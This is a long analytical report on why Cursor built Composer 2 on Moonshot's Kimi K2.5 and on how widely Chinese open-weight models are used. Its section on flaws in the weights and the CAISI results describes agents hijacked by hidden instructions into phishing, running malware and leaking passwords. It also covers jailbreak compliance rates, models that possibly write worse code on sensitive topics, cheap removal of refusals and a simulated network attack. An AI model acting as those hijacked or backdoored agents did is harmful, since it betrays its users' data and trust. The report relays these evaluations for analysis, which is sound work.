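FreshBench, the first test, consists of factual questions about programming. Cursor took them from sessions in which an earlier Composer had to read a library's source code or search the web before it could continue. In the state-tracking test, the model receives a long series of edits to a file and must reproduce the final version. The score is roughly the number of characters it gets wrong. For the third test, Cursor added up the loss over every token of its private code.

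| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 103 | no figure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9% | 65 | no figure |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 27 | no figure |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.1% | 69 | no figure |
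| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.7% | 177 | no figure |

Kimi beat GLM-5 on all three tests, but it beat DeepSeek V3.2 only on FreshBench. DeepSeek predicted Cursor's code best, which is hard to reconcile with Aman Sanger's public explanation that Kimi was the strongest on tests based on perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the model that predicts the text best has the lowest perplexity.

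The two statements could both be true if Sanger was comparing average loss per token. The table gives total loss, and dividing the same total by more tokens gives a lower average. But for Kimi to have the lower average, its tokenizer would have had to produce about 18 percent more tokens than DeepSeek's for the same code. Total loss is also the fairer measure, because it does not depend on how a model splits the text into tokens. Sanger may have meant tests that Cursor did not publish, or may have been imprecise.

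Kimi's 14-point lead on FreshBench probably mattered a lot in Cursor's choice, but the test may not have been neutral. Its questions come from gaps in the knowledge of earlier Composer models, so it would be unusually hard for any model closely related to their base. Cursor has never named that base. If it was a DeepSeek model, which is only a guess, the test put DeepSeek V3.2 at a disadvantage.

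According to Federico Cassano, continued pretraining is good at adding knowledge of libraries, so Cursor could have expected to close some of this gap itself. That makes its other stated reason, that Kimi ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure, more interesting, though Cursor gave no figures for this.

These tests only roughly predict how good the finished agent will be. GPT-5.4 was worse at state tracking than all three Chinese models, yet it beat Composer 2 on every coding benchmark Cursor reported. Cursor ignored coding-agent benchmarks when choosing a base because RL changes the abilities they measure so much. By the same reasoning, a Western model's low rank on such benchmarks does not prove it would have made a poor base.

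DeepSeek V3.2 was close enough to Moonshot's model that Cursor could probably have built a competitive Composer 2 on it. In March 2026, Cursor depended more on Chinese open weights than on Moonshot in particular.

### The Western models of March 2026

VentureBeat reviewed the American models that Cursor had passed over. It considered Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, released in April 2025, very weak. Meta had postponed the far larger Behemoth indefinitely. Google's Gemma 3 had at most 27 billion parameters, a size better suited to a single chip than to a demanding coding agent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, came out on 11 March, eight days before Composer 2 and too late to be its base.

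That left gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. VentureBeat's first explanation for Cursor choosing Kimi is that gpt-oss-120b was too "thin", because it uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and Kimi uses 32 billion. Those numbers are right, and a model that computes less per token may well be worse at hard tasks, but VentureBeat cites no experiment that measures the effect. It also states as fact that Cursor had calculated that it needed the larger number, though Cursor has published no such calculation.

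The article also contains a counterexample, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token but beats Nemotron 3 Super, which uses 12 billion, on benchmarks of mathematics and code reasoning. Total size is probably the better argument for K2.5, which has almost nine times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b in which to store facts about programming libraries. A FreshBench score for gpt-oss-120b would show how much this matters, but Cursor has not published one.

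VentureBeat's second explanation is that OpenAI's open models are "post-training brittle", meaning that they lose earlier abilities during intensive RL training. Its only evidence is a "quiet reputation among elite developer circles", and it names no developer or experiment. The claim could be true, but it is a rumour until someone tests it. A company could do so by giving gpt-oss-120b and K2.5 the same RL training and comparing the results.

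Neither explanation applies to Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025 and VentureBeat did not mention. It has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them per token, more than Kimi does, so size alone did not rule out every Western base. Cursor has not said whether it considered Mistral Large 3.

Tunguz offered a simpler reason, that American open models were older. By his count, the leading ones were eight months old on average and their Chinese counterparts seven weeks. This is plausible, because newer models have usually been trained with better methods and on more recent software. But the average depends heavily on which models count as leading, and Tunguz does not list them. Nemotron 3 Super, for example, was days old at the time. Age is also an unreliable sign of quality, since DeepSeek V3.2 was older than K2.5 and still predicted Cursor's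 code better.

The Chinese models were probably the best bases available, but nobody has shown that Composer 2 would have failed on a Western one. Even the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), determined opponents of Chinese models, accept the first point. They found in a joint report that the United States still lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

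### The choice at the end of 2026

VentureBeat had expected Nvidia's Nemotron models and Google's forthcoming Gemma 4 to narrow the gap, but they did not close it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed.

Moonshot released a still stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Franzen reports that in Artificial Analysis' tests it scored 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13 percent for Kimi K3, and ranked fourth among all models on the firm's general index. Moonshot's own figures put it just behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench (65.7 versus 66.4 percent) but far behind on the scientific version of the test (38.1 versus 63.3 percent). K3.1 Pro has about three times as many parameters as K2.5, so training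 it further would take far more chips than Cursor needed for the same amount of training.

American companies can now choose a recent American open-weight model, but it is not the strongest one for coding. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and promotes it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. Another Western developer, Mistral, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

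Published scores may exaggerate how strong Chinese models are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, has tested several of them on tasks that their developers could not have seen. In one private benchmark, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The table shows some results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu.

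| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from very strong ones. But CAISI noticed a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4, which looked competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen and worse on several others. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results. American open models' published scores could be inflated in the same way, so these figures do not show that those models are closer to the Chinese ones than they appear.

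Companies that only want to use a model can do better than Chinese weights by paying for a closed American one. How much more this costs depends on which models are compared. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) puts Chinese open models at $1.15 to $4.95 per million tokens and Western alternatives at $30 to $35. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, costs $2 for input and $10 for output, which Franzen says is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company that switched from Kimi to Opus would therefore pay twice as much per token, a much smaller increase than Faisal's figures imply.

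A company that wants to do what Cursor did needs a model's weights, so a closed model is no replacement. Unlike most companies, Cursor could switch to Grok, because SpaceX, its owner since August, develops the Grok models and already works on them with Cursor. 快科技 (Kuai Keji) considers the move inevitable, although it thinks Grok is not yet outstanding at programming. Cursor has not announced a new base.

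Switching to another base model would take more work for Cursor than for an ordinary user of Kimi. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi's weights further, which took most of the compute by Lee Robinson's figure, and it would have to repeat that training on a new base. It could reuse its simulated environments, training data and reward, so the second attempt should take less work than the first.

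### Data in China and flaws in the weights

One reason an American company might avoid a Chinese model is that its data could end up in China if it uses a Chinese company's app or sends requests to that company's servers. Running downloaded weights on servers in the United States does not by itself send data to China, because the weights are only numbers and cannot transmit anything. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models this way, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). One of them handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. For Composer 2's training, Fireworks AI ran the model in the United States and Europe.

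Commentators often confuse using a Chinese company's app with running its downloaded weights. Tunguz writes that Microsoft and News Corp have banned Chinese models entirely, but his source is a list of bans on DeepSeek's technology. A ban on an app that sends employees' questions to China is no evidence that the company considers the downloaded weights dangerous.

The other reason is that the weights themselves may be flawed, which running them in America does not fix. A model may be easy to manipulate, may repeat Chinese government positions, or may have been trained to behave badly in rare situations. The two risks combine when hidden instructions hijack an agent, which may then send the user's private data to the attacker, as CAISI explains. The attacker could be anyone and does not need the model's developer to be involved.

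### What the American tests found

The hijacking figure that Tunguz cited comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

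Tunguz and others have applied this to Chinese models in general. CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's, and newer results differ. For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI placed agents in a simulated office and hid attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each situation, but none hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then had an automated system develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking therefore differs between Chinese developers and can improve quickly. Composer 2 would need its own test, because further training with tools may have made it easier or harder to hijack than K2.5, but Cursor's technical report doesn't include one.

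The NIST announcement also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. This would matter very little in a code editor, though it would matter a lot in a news product. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics, a more worrying result for programmers.

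This could be sabotage or a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects, which could make its work worse whenever those subjects come up. Either way, someone building a website for a banned religious group, for example, could get worse code than someone building a shop, without noticing.

Cursor's training may not have removed such a flaw if K2.5 had one. RL changes behavior that affects the reward, and Cursor's tasks reflected developers' most common requests. A weakness that appears only with rare political words would seldom have lowered the reward. But the committees overstate the problem when they write that every adapted model carries the original's "training and behavior". Composer 2 and K2.5 behave very differently on ordinary programming tasks. Each adapted model has to be tested to find out which of the original's behaviors remain.

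CAISI's political position is a reason to read its conclusions with some care. In the DeepSeek announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported the model's good results on hijacking, which an agency trying to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to do.

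Some of the tests concern a different danger, that outsiders could use the models for attacks. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. According to TechInformed, it completed the full 32-step attack in one of ten attempts after the testers gave it initial access. Companies have reason to fear such attacks, but giving up Kimi would not prevent them, because attackers can download it too.

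Anyone who has an open-weight model can also try to remove its safeguards, so an American model would have the same problem as a Chinese one. Bot Mutiny reports that cutting one Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95 percent of requests to between 3 and 6 percent cost about $4,400.

### The House report of November 2026

The two House committees began investigating in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. In the full title of their announcement, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they claim that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. They also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities through distillation.

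In the foreword, the Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are even harder to deal with, since anyone can download, modify and rename them.

Composer 2 supports their point that a model is hard to trace, since its origin became public only because a developer looked at the network traffic. The comparison is weaker for removal, because replacing a model doesn't require work on towers. DoorDash told the committees that one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The comparison fits Cursor somewhat better, because Cursor has to repeat its training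 to replace a model.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Bot Mutiny summarize the report's 12 recommendations. They include:

- an American initiative to develop open-weight models
- a standard for documenting where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for exceptions
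- a ban in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

None of these proposals is law, and none would ban private use generally, so Cursor could keep using Kimi for most customers. It could still lose business with federal agencies and their contractors, which may be reason enough for a large software company to change its base model. The documentation standard would affect all customers. If it covered the origin of adapted models, Cursor would have had to name K2.5 at launch. Unlike a ban, the standard would let companies use the best base they can find and let their customers decide whether they object.

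Faisal reports that DeepSeek has been banned from federal civilian systems since October and that the Trump administration is considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

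The companies in the report have said little. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", which suggests a political concern rather than a flaw it had found in Kimi. Cursor, SpaceX and DoorDash did not answer CNBC's questions about the report, Constantin writes, and Airbnb declined to comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always choose the lower initial cost over security. Airbnb and Cursor could reply that running the weights outside China removes the most obvious security problem.

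In July, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *China blows past America on AI* (2026) described Silicon Valley as overwhelmingly against proposals to ban or severely limit Chinese open models, and warned in its headline that Congress might stop America from catching up. The practical case against a broader ban is that American startups would lose a good base model before they had an equally good replacement, while competitors in other countries could keep using it. The committees' own finding about the lack of an American alternative supports this argument.

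Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says that Chinese models offer 90 percent of an American model's capabilities at a lower price, and that American AI companies want Washington to act against distillation. Developers of closed models have a legitimate complaint if others copy their work, but they would also gain customers if restrictions made cheap Chinese models harder to use.

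### How long the supply will last

Cursor can keep its copy of K2.5 whatever Moonshot does next. But a coding model built on old weights falls behind, so Cursor must either keep getting new base models from others or pretrain its own.

Moonshot has already moved from a standard open-source licence with an added naming condition, used for K2.5, to a custom licence for K3. According to TechInformed, the K3 licence still allows other companies to run the model on their own infrastructure. The House committees write more generally that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Such a clause would let Moonshot set a price for a base model that was previously free, and a company of Cursor's size would be the obvious customer to charge.

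Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November under what Franzen calls an open licence. Beijing could intervene, since the House committees mention reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

American suppliers can also stop releasing open weights. Tunguz points out that Meta, once the leading American developer of open models, turned to closed ones in 2025. He is more hopeful about Nvidia, which has committed $26 billion to open models over five years. Nvidia has a lasting reason to give weights away because it sells more chips when more companies train and run their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they have much less reason to publish weights that customers could use instead.

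The greatest threat to the supply of Chinese weights may come from the US government. Chinese companies have got around restrictions on buying advanced chips by renting them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Faisal reports that the rule has already forced Moonshot to cancel a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

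The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. K2, K2.5 and K3 came out six months apart, which fits that estimate. With one release a year, the newest base would be six months old on average instead of three, which is not much newer than the American models that Tunguz considered too old for Cursor.

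## Whether Chinese open-weight models drive global AI

Cursor picked the best base model it could get, and that model was Chinese. In the Global Times, Tian Feng made the much broader claim that Chinese models drive AI development worldwide. "Drive" could mean at least four things: developers download Chinese models more than others, Chinese models account for a large share of global AI use, important products depend on them, or Chinese laboratories set the direction of research. Each meaning needs its own evidence, because a model can lead in downloads and still have little effect on research.

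### Downloads

Developers mostly get open weights from Hugging Face, a website where companies publish models. For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026), whose ATOM Project promotes investment in open models, tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models there. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and then widened their lead.

| Models | Total downloads by March 2026 |
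|---|---|
| All Chinese models | 1.15 billion |
| Alibaba's Qwen alone | 942 million |
| All American models | 723 million |
| Meta's Llama alone | 476 million |
| All European models | 163 million |

The Chinese lead in downloads comes largely from Alibaba's Qwen, which accounts for 82 percent of the Chinese total. Qwen passed Llama in downloads in September 2025 and had almost twice as many six months later. All other Chinese models together, including DeepSeek and Kimi, had about 208 million downloads, far fewer than the American models.

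Download counts overstate use because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated programs. A company's test system that fetches a fresh copy of a small model 50 times a day adds more than 18,000 downloads a year, even if no customer ever uses the model. Such systems more often use small models because they load quickly, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of all downloads. By late May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads and Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million, although K2.5 has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

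For large models, download counts can also be too low, because a hosting company such as Fireworks AI can download K2.5 once and run it for thousands of customers.

Comparing models of similar size is fairer. Lambert and Brand sort them into seven size classes, and an American model was the most downloaded in four of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Cursor had passed over, had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the next model in its class. Llama models ranked first in two classes, partly because older models have had more time to accumulate downloads. Qwen leads overall because Alibaba publishes many popular models in many sizes.

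Lambert and Brand argue that other data on use show the same trend as downloads. The trends match for countries but much less for individual models. Llama had dropped out of the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter by August 2025, but it was still second in downloads in March 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash accounted for 27 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, a month after its release, but did not have a comparable number of downloads.

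Derivatives, the adapted models that developers upload to Hugging Face, are closer to what Cursor built. In February 2026, 70 percent of new derivatives started from Chinese models, nearly all of them from Qwen. Qwen's share may have been unusually high that month because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40 percent or more. These figures count every derivative with more than five downloads equally, whether it is a hobbyist's experiment or a company's main product. They exclude Composer 2 because Cursor never published its weights.

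### Use on OpenRouter

Counting tokens comes closer to measuring use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. It is the source of the popular statistic that Chinese models' share of tokens grew from 1.2 percent to nearly 30 percent in about a year.

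The statistic compares the lowest week with the highest ones. Chinese open-weight models had 1.2 percent of the tokens in a week of late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. Over the whole year to November 2025, they averaged 13.0 percent, slightly less than open-weight models from the rest of the world, at 13.7 percent. Closed models from outside China averaged 70 percent. (Lambert and Brand give a Chinese share of 72.7 percent for January 2026, but theirs is a share of the most-used open models only.)

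The study covers people and companies that send requests through OpenRouter. More than half of the use came from outside the United States. But 83 percent of the tokens were in English and only 5 percent in simplified Chinese, so customers in China do not explain the growth. Developers use OpenRouter mainly because it lets them switch easily between hundreds of models. A company that has settled on Claude or ChatGPT has less reason to use it, so the platform probably attracts customers who care more than most about price.

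People also use the models for different things. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40 to 60 percent of Qwen's. A long role-playing session can use as many tokens as a difficult programming task, but it is little evidence of which models businesses rely on.

Growth in 2026 has made the old figure far too low for OpenRouter itself. The table gives weekly figures, in trillions of tokens, from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026).

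| Week in 2026 | All models | Chinese | American | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44.0 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66.3 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 |

Chinese models seem to have nearly six times as many tokens as American ones in the November week, but the national totals apparently include only the nine most-used models. The remaining tokens belong to less-used models from every country. This would also explain why the combined Chinese and American total in Chu's report grew by about 32 trillion tokens in a week when the whole platform grew by only 6 trillion. A model that enters the top nine adds all its tokens to its country's total at once.

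The Chinese share in November was therefore at least 53 percent, and the American share was between 9 and 47 percent. One cheap model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 31 percent of all tokens on the platform. Yicai counted this as the thirtieth week in a row that Chinese models led, so the run began around the start of May. The lead that Lv Qian reported in March had lapsed at least briefly before then.

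American companies on OpenRouter have also shifted toward Chinese models. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that they had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in every week since 8 February, up from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* put the share at about 58 percent in July, after a brief rise to 63 percent. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the top American ones.

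### How much of the world's use this is

Chu describes OpenRouter's total as the tokens that AI models processed "worldwide", but Yicai warns that the figures are not market shares. The total excludes requests sent directly to a model's developer or a cloud provider, as well as the use of consumer apps and of models that companies run on their own servers.

OpenRouter's figures leave out much American use, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to their customers. They also leave out most use inside China, where people have many domestic apps and Anthropic does not sell Claude. Chinese models' share of tokens worldwide could therefore be higher or lower than their share on OpenRouter.

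For American businesses, spending records are a better measure of AI use. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July, 6.1 percent of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for a platform that hosts open models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic's market share among businesses was 43.5 percent and OpenAI's was 39.7 percent. Chinese models lead among American companies on OpenRouter, but only a small minority of American companies use such platforms.

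Ramp's figure misses companies that run open weights on their own servers or use them inside another company's product. Cursor's customers, for example, pay Cursor rather than the developer of the underlying model. The undercount is probably large for programming, where several popular tools now include Chinese models, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Chinese models thus account for at least half of the traffic on one large international marketplace. It is unproven that they account for most use worldwide, and very unlikely that they account for most use by American businesses.

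### Products that use Chinese models

The companies below use Chinese models in different ways, and some depend on them much more than others.

| Company | Chinese model | Use | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Base of Composer 2 | A developer found it, then Cursor confirmed it |
| Thomson Reuters | Qwen | Base of an in-house model for document review | Company announcement |
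| Harvey | Kimi K3 | Base of its legal model | Company announcement |
| Airbnb | Qwen | Conversations with guests and hosts | Chief executive's public statement in October 2025 |
| DoorDash | Several models | Includes one model built into a larger system | Company's answers to the House |
| Cloudflare | Kimi K2.5 | Checking code for security flaws | Company announcement |
| GitHub | Kimi K2.7 Code and K3 | Options in its coding assistant, Copilot | Company announcements |
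| Coinbase | Not named | Reducing costs | Company statement |

Thomson Reuters is one of the strongest cases after Cursor. According to Nolan, the company adapted Qwen into a system called Snowdon, then built its Thomson-1 model on that. Thomson-1 will take over document-review tasks that previously ran on Claude. The company's technology chief, Joel Hron, said that deeply specializing a strong open model can produce capable AI at lower cost.

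GitHub's case is weaker evidence of dependence. On 1 July, GitHub (2026) made Kimi K2.7 Code the first open-weight model that Copilot users could select, running it on Microsoft's cloud. Business customers got access a week later, with the model off by default (GitHub, *Kimi K2.7 now available for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026). Kimi K3 followed in August, and GitHub (2026) runs it on Fireworks AI. Copilot would work without either model, and their availability doesn't show how many developers choose them. But the announcements do show that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, accepts Chinese weights on servers it controls or chooses, although Tunguz had listed it among the companies that banned Chinese models entirely.

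In a few reports, readers could mistake a person's preference for a company's dependence. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models*, quote Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Krikorian switched to Kimi K3 for many daily tasks, but this does not mean that Firefox runs on Kimi.

Any such list is too short, because a company can adapt open weights and sell the result without telling anyone, as Cursor did at first. Political pressure gives companies a reason to keep quiet. In April, the House committees opened their investigation and accused Airbnb and Cursor's parent of building on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)). In July, they sent DoorDash a letter about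 its use of Chinese AI (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

A longer list would still not show what is typical, because American companies make the news for using a Chinese model but rarely for using Claude. To find out, someone would have to identify the base model of each AI product in a random sample, and companies have little reason to disclose it.

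Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan that many companies fine-tune open models on specialized data. But Jon Gordner, who runs the software startup Comment.io, said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that a cheaper model wasn't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing its mistakes. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI currently subsidize their subscriptions, and that he expected to look at Chinese models once the discounts end.

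Some important AI products, including ones from Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters, are therefore built on Chinese models. The evidence doesn't show that most AI products are built this way.

### Methods from Chinese laboratories

Composer 2 contains Chinese research as well as Chinese weights, and some of that research came with K2.5. A model has to store information about every token it has read so that it can refer back to earlier text, which takes a lot of memory in long coding sessions. K2.5 compresses this information using multi-head latent attention, a method from DeepSeek. Cursor had to work with that method once it chose K2.5, so its presence in Composer 2 is not separate evidence of Chinese influence.

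Cursor's own choices are better evidence. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor used DeepEP, DeepSeek's public software for sending each token to the chips that hold the right experts and collecting the results. Its RL method is derived from GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It also adopted a method for replaying expert choices that Ma and colleagues, a Chinese team, had published only months earlier. Cursor could have used alternatives to each.

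Composer 2 shows how freely methods move between countries, so it is a poor example of any single country setting the direction of AI. Cursor used a version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues, working in Singapore, had corrected, and GRPO simplified PPO, a method that OpenAI published in 2017. Cursor got the idea of predicting several tokens ahead, which makes Composer 2 faster, from both Meta's researchers and DeepSeek. It ran its training on PyTorch, which came from Meta, and Ray, which came from Berkeley, and wrote much of its low-level code with Stanford's ThunderKittens. Its way of updating weights in the middle of a rollout resembles PipelineRL, from the software company ServiceNow. The mixture-of-experts design that Moonshot used also builds on earlier work at Google.

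Chinese designs have also changed tools that others use. Cursor worked with the research company Colfax to adapt FlashAttention 4, a widely used program for one of the slowest parts of a model's computation, to the unusual dimensions of DeepSeek's attention method. Engineers call these dimensions "DeepSeek shapes". The public version now supports them, which makes it easier for any laboratory to train a model of this design. This work and Thinking Machines' decision to follow DeepSeek V3's architecture for Inkling show that Western engineers treat a Chinese design as close to a standard.

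Scientists also use Chinese models as research material. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models appear in scientific papers. Among papers that used only one family of models, Qwen appeared in 22.0 percent, Google's open-weight Gemma in 1.9 percent and gpt-oss in 0.7 percent. Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight use in these papers. The figures imply that about 44 percent of these papers used an open-weight model of any origin, so most used a closed model. Among papers from 2026 that compared several families, 62.1 percent included Qwen.

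This gives Alibaba an easily overlooked influence. If researchers test new training methods mainly on Qwen, those that happen to suit Qwen will look better than they are in general, and others may never get published. Cursor, too, used a small Qwen model to test whether continued pretraining would help.

To say that Chinese models also influence the direction of research is a stronger claim. The largest recent change was the move to models that reason at length before answering, which Aubakirova and colleagues date to OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek published open weights and a detailed recipe for such a model, R1, which made it possible for many others to follow OpenAI's lead. Closed laboratories publish few details of their training, so outsiders don't know how much these laboratories have since taken from Chinese papers.

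### Ability, revenue and chips

A common objection is that American closed models are better. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited a January estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has since narrowed, at least in some areas. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot described K3 as performing "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, and K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in Artificial Analysis' general index in October. But Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-testing platform Arena, told Chan and O'Brien in July that Chinese models still lagged across the full range of abilities.

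This objection defeats the claim that Chinese models lead AI in ability, but it barely weakens the claims about downloads and use, because many customers do not need the best model. Nolan reports that Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic.

A stronger objection to token counts is that they don't measure revenue. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, charges $0.15 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the most-used models on OpenRouter, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $4. If those prices had applied to every Chinese and American token in the November table, customers would have spent about $17 million on the Chinese models and $77 million on the American ones, even though the Chinese models processed almost six times as many tokens. Real prices vary a lot, but Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, similarly estimates that OpenRouter's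 revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as usage shifted to Chinese models.

The developers' revenues fit this picture. DeepSeek, whose models lead the token rankings, had revenue of only about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, and Yicai concedes that Chinese companies struggle to make money from their traffic. A technology can be important even if it earns little for the people who write it, as free software such as Linux does. But low revenue still matters because Chinese developers have to pay for the next generation of models.

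Chinese developers' dependence on American chips is the hardest to end. DeepSeek trained V3 and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s, which the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In July, the US government also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). That accusation concerns one company, and nobody has published a full count of the chips used for Chinese models. But Moonshot reportedly expects to make major releases half as often if it loses access to rented Nvidia chips, which suggests it has no equally good replacement.

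A country can drive a field while depending on a foreign supplier. American laboratories depend on factories in Taiwan for the same chips, but the US government is deliberately restricting China's supply. If it can halve the pace of Moonshot's releases, the pace of Chinese AI depends partly on US policy.

### The distillation dispute

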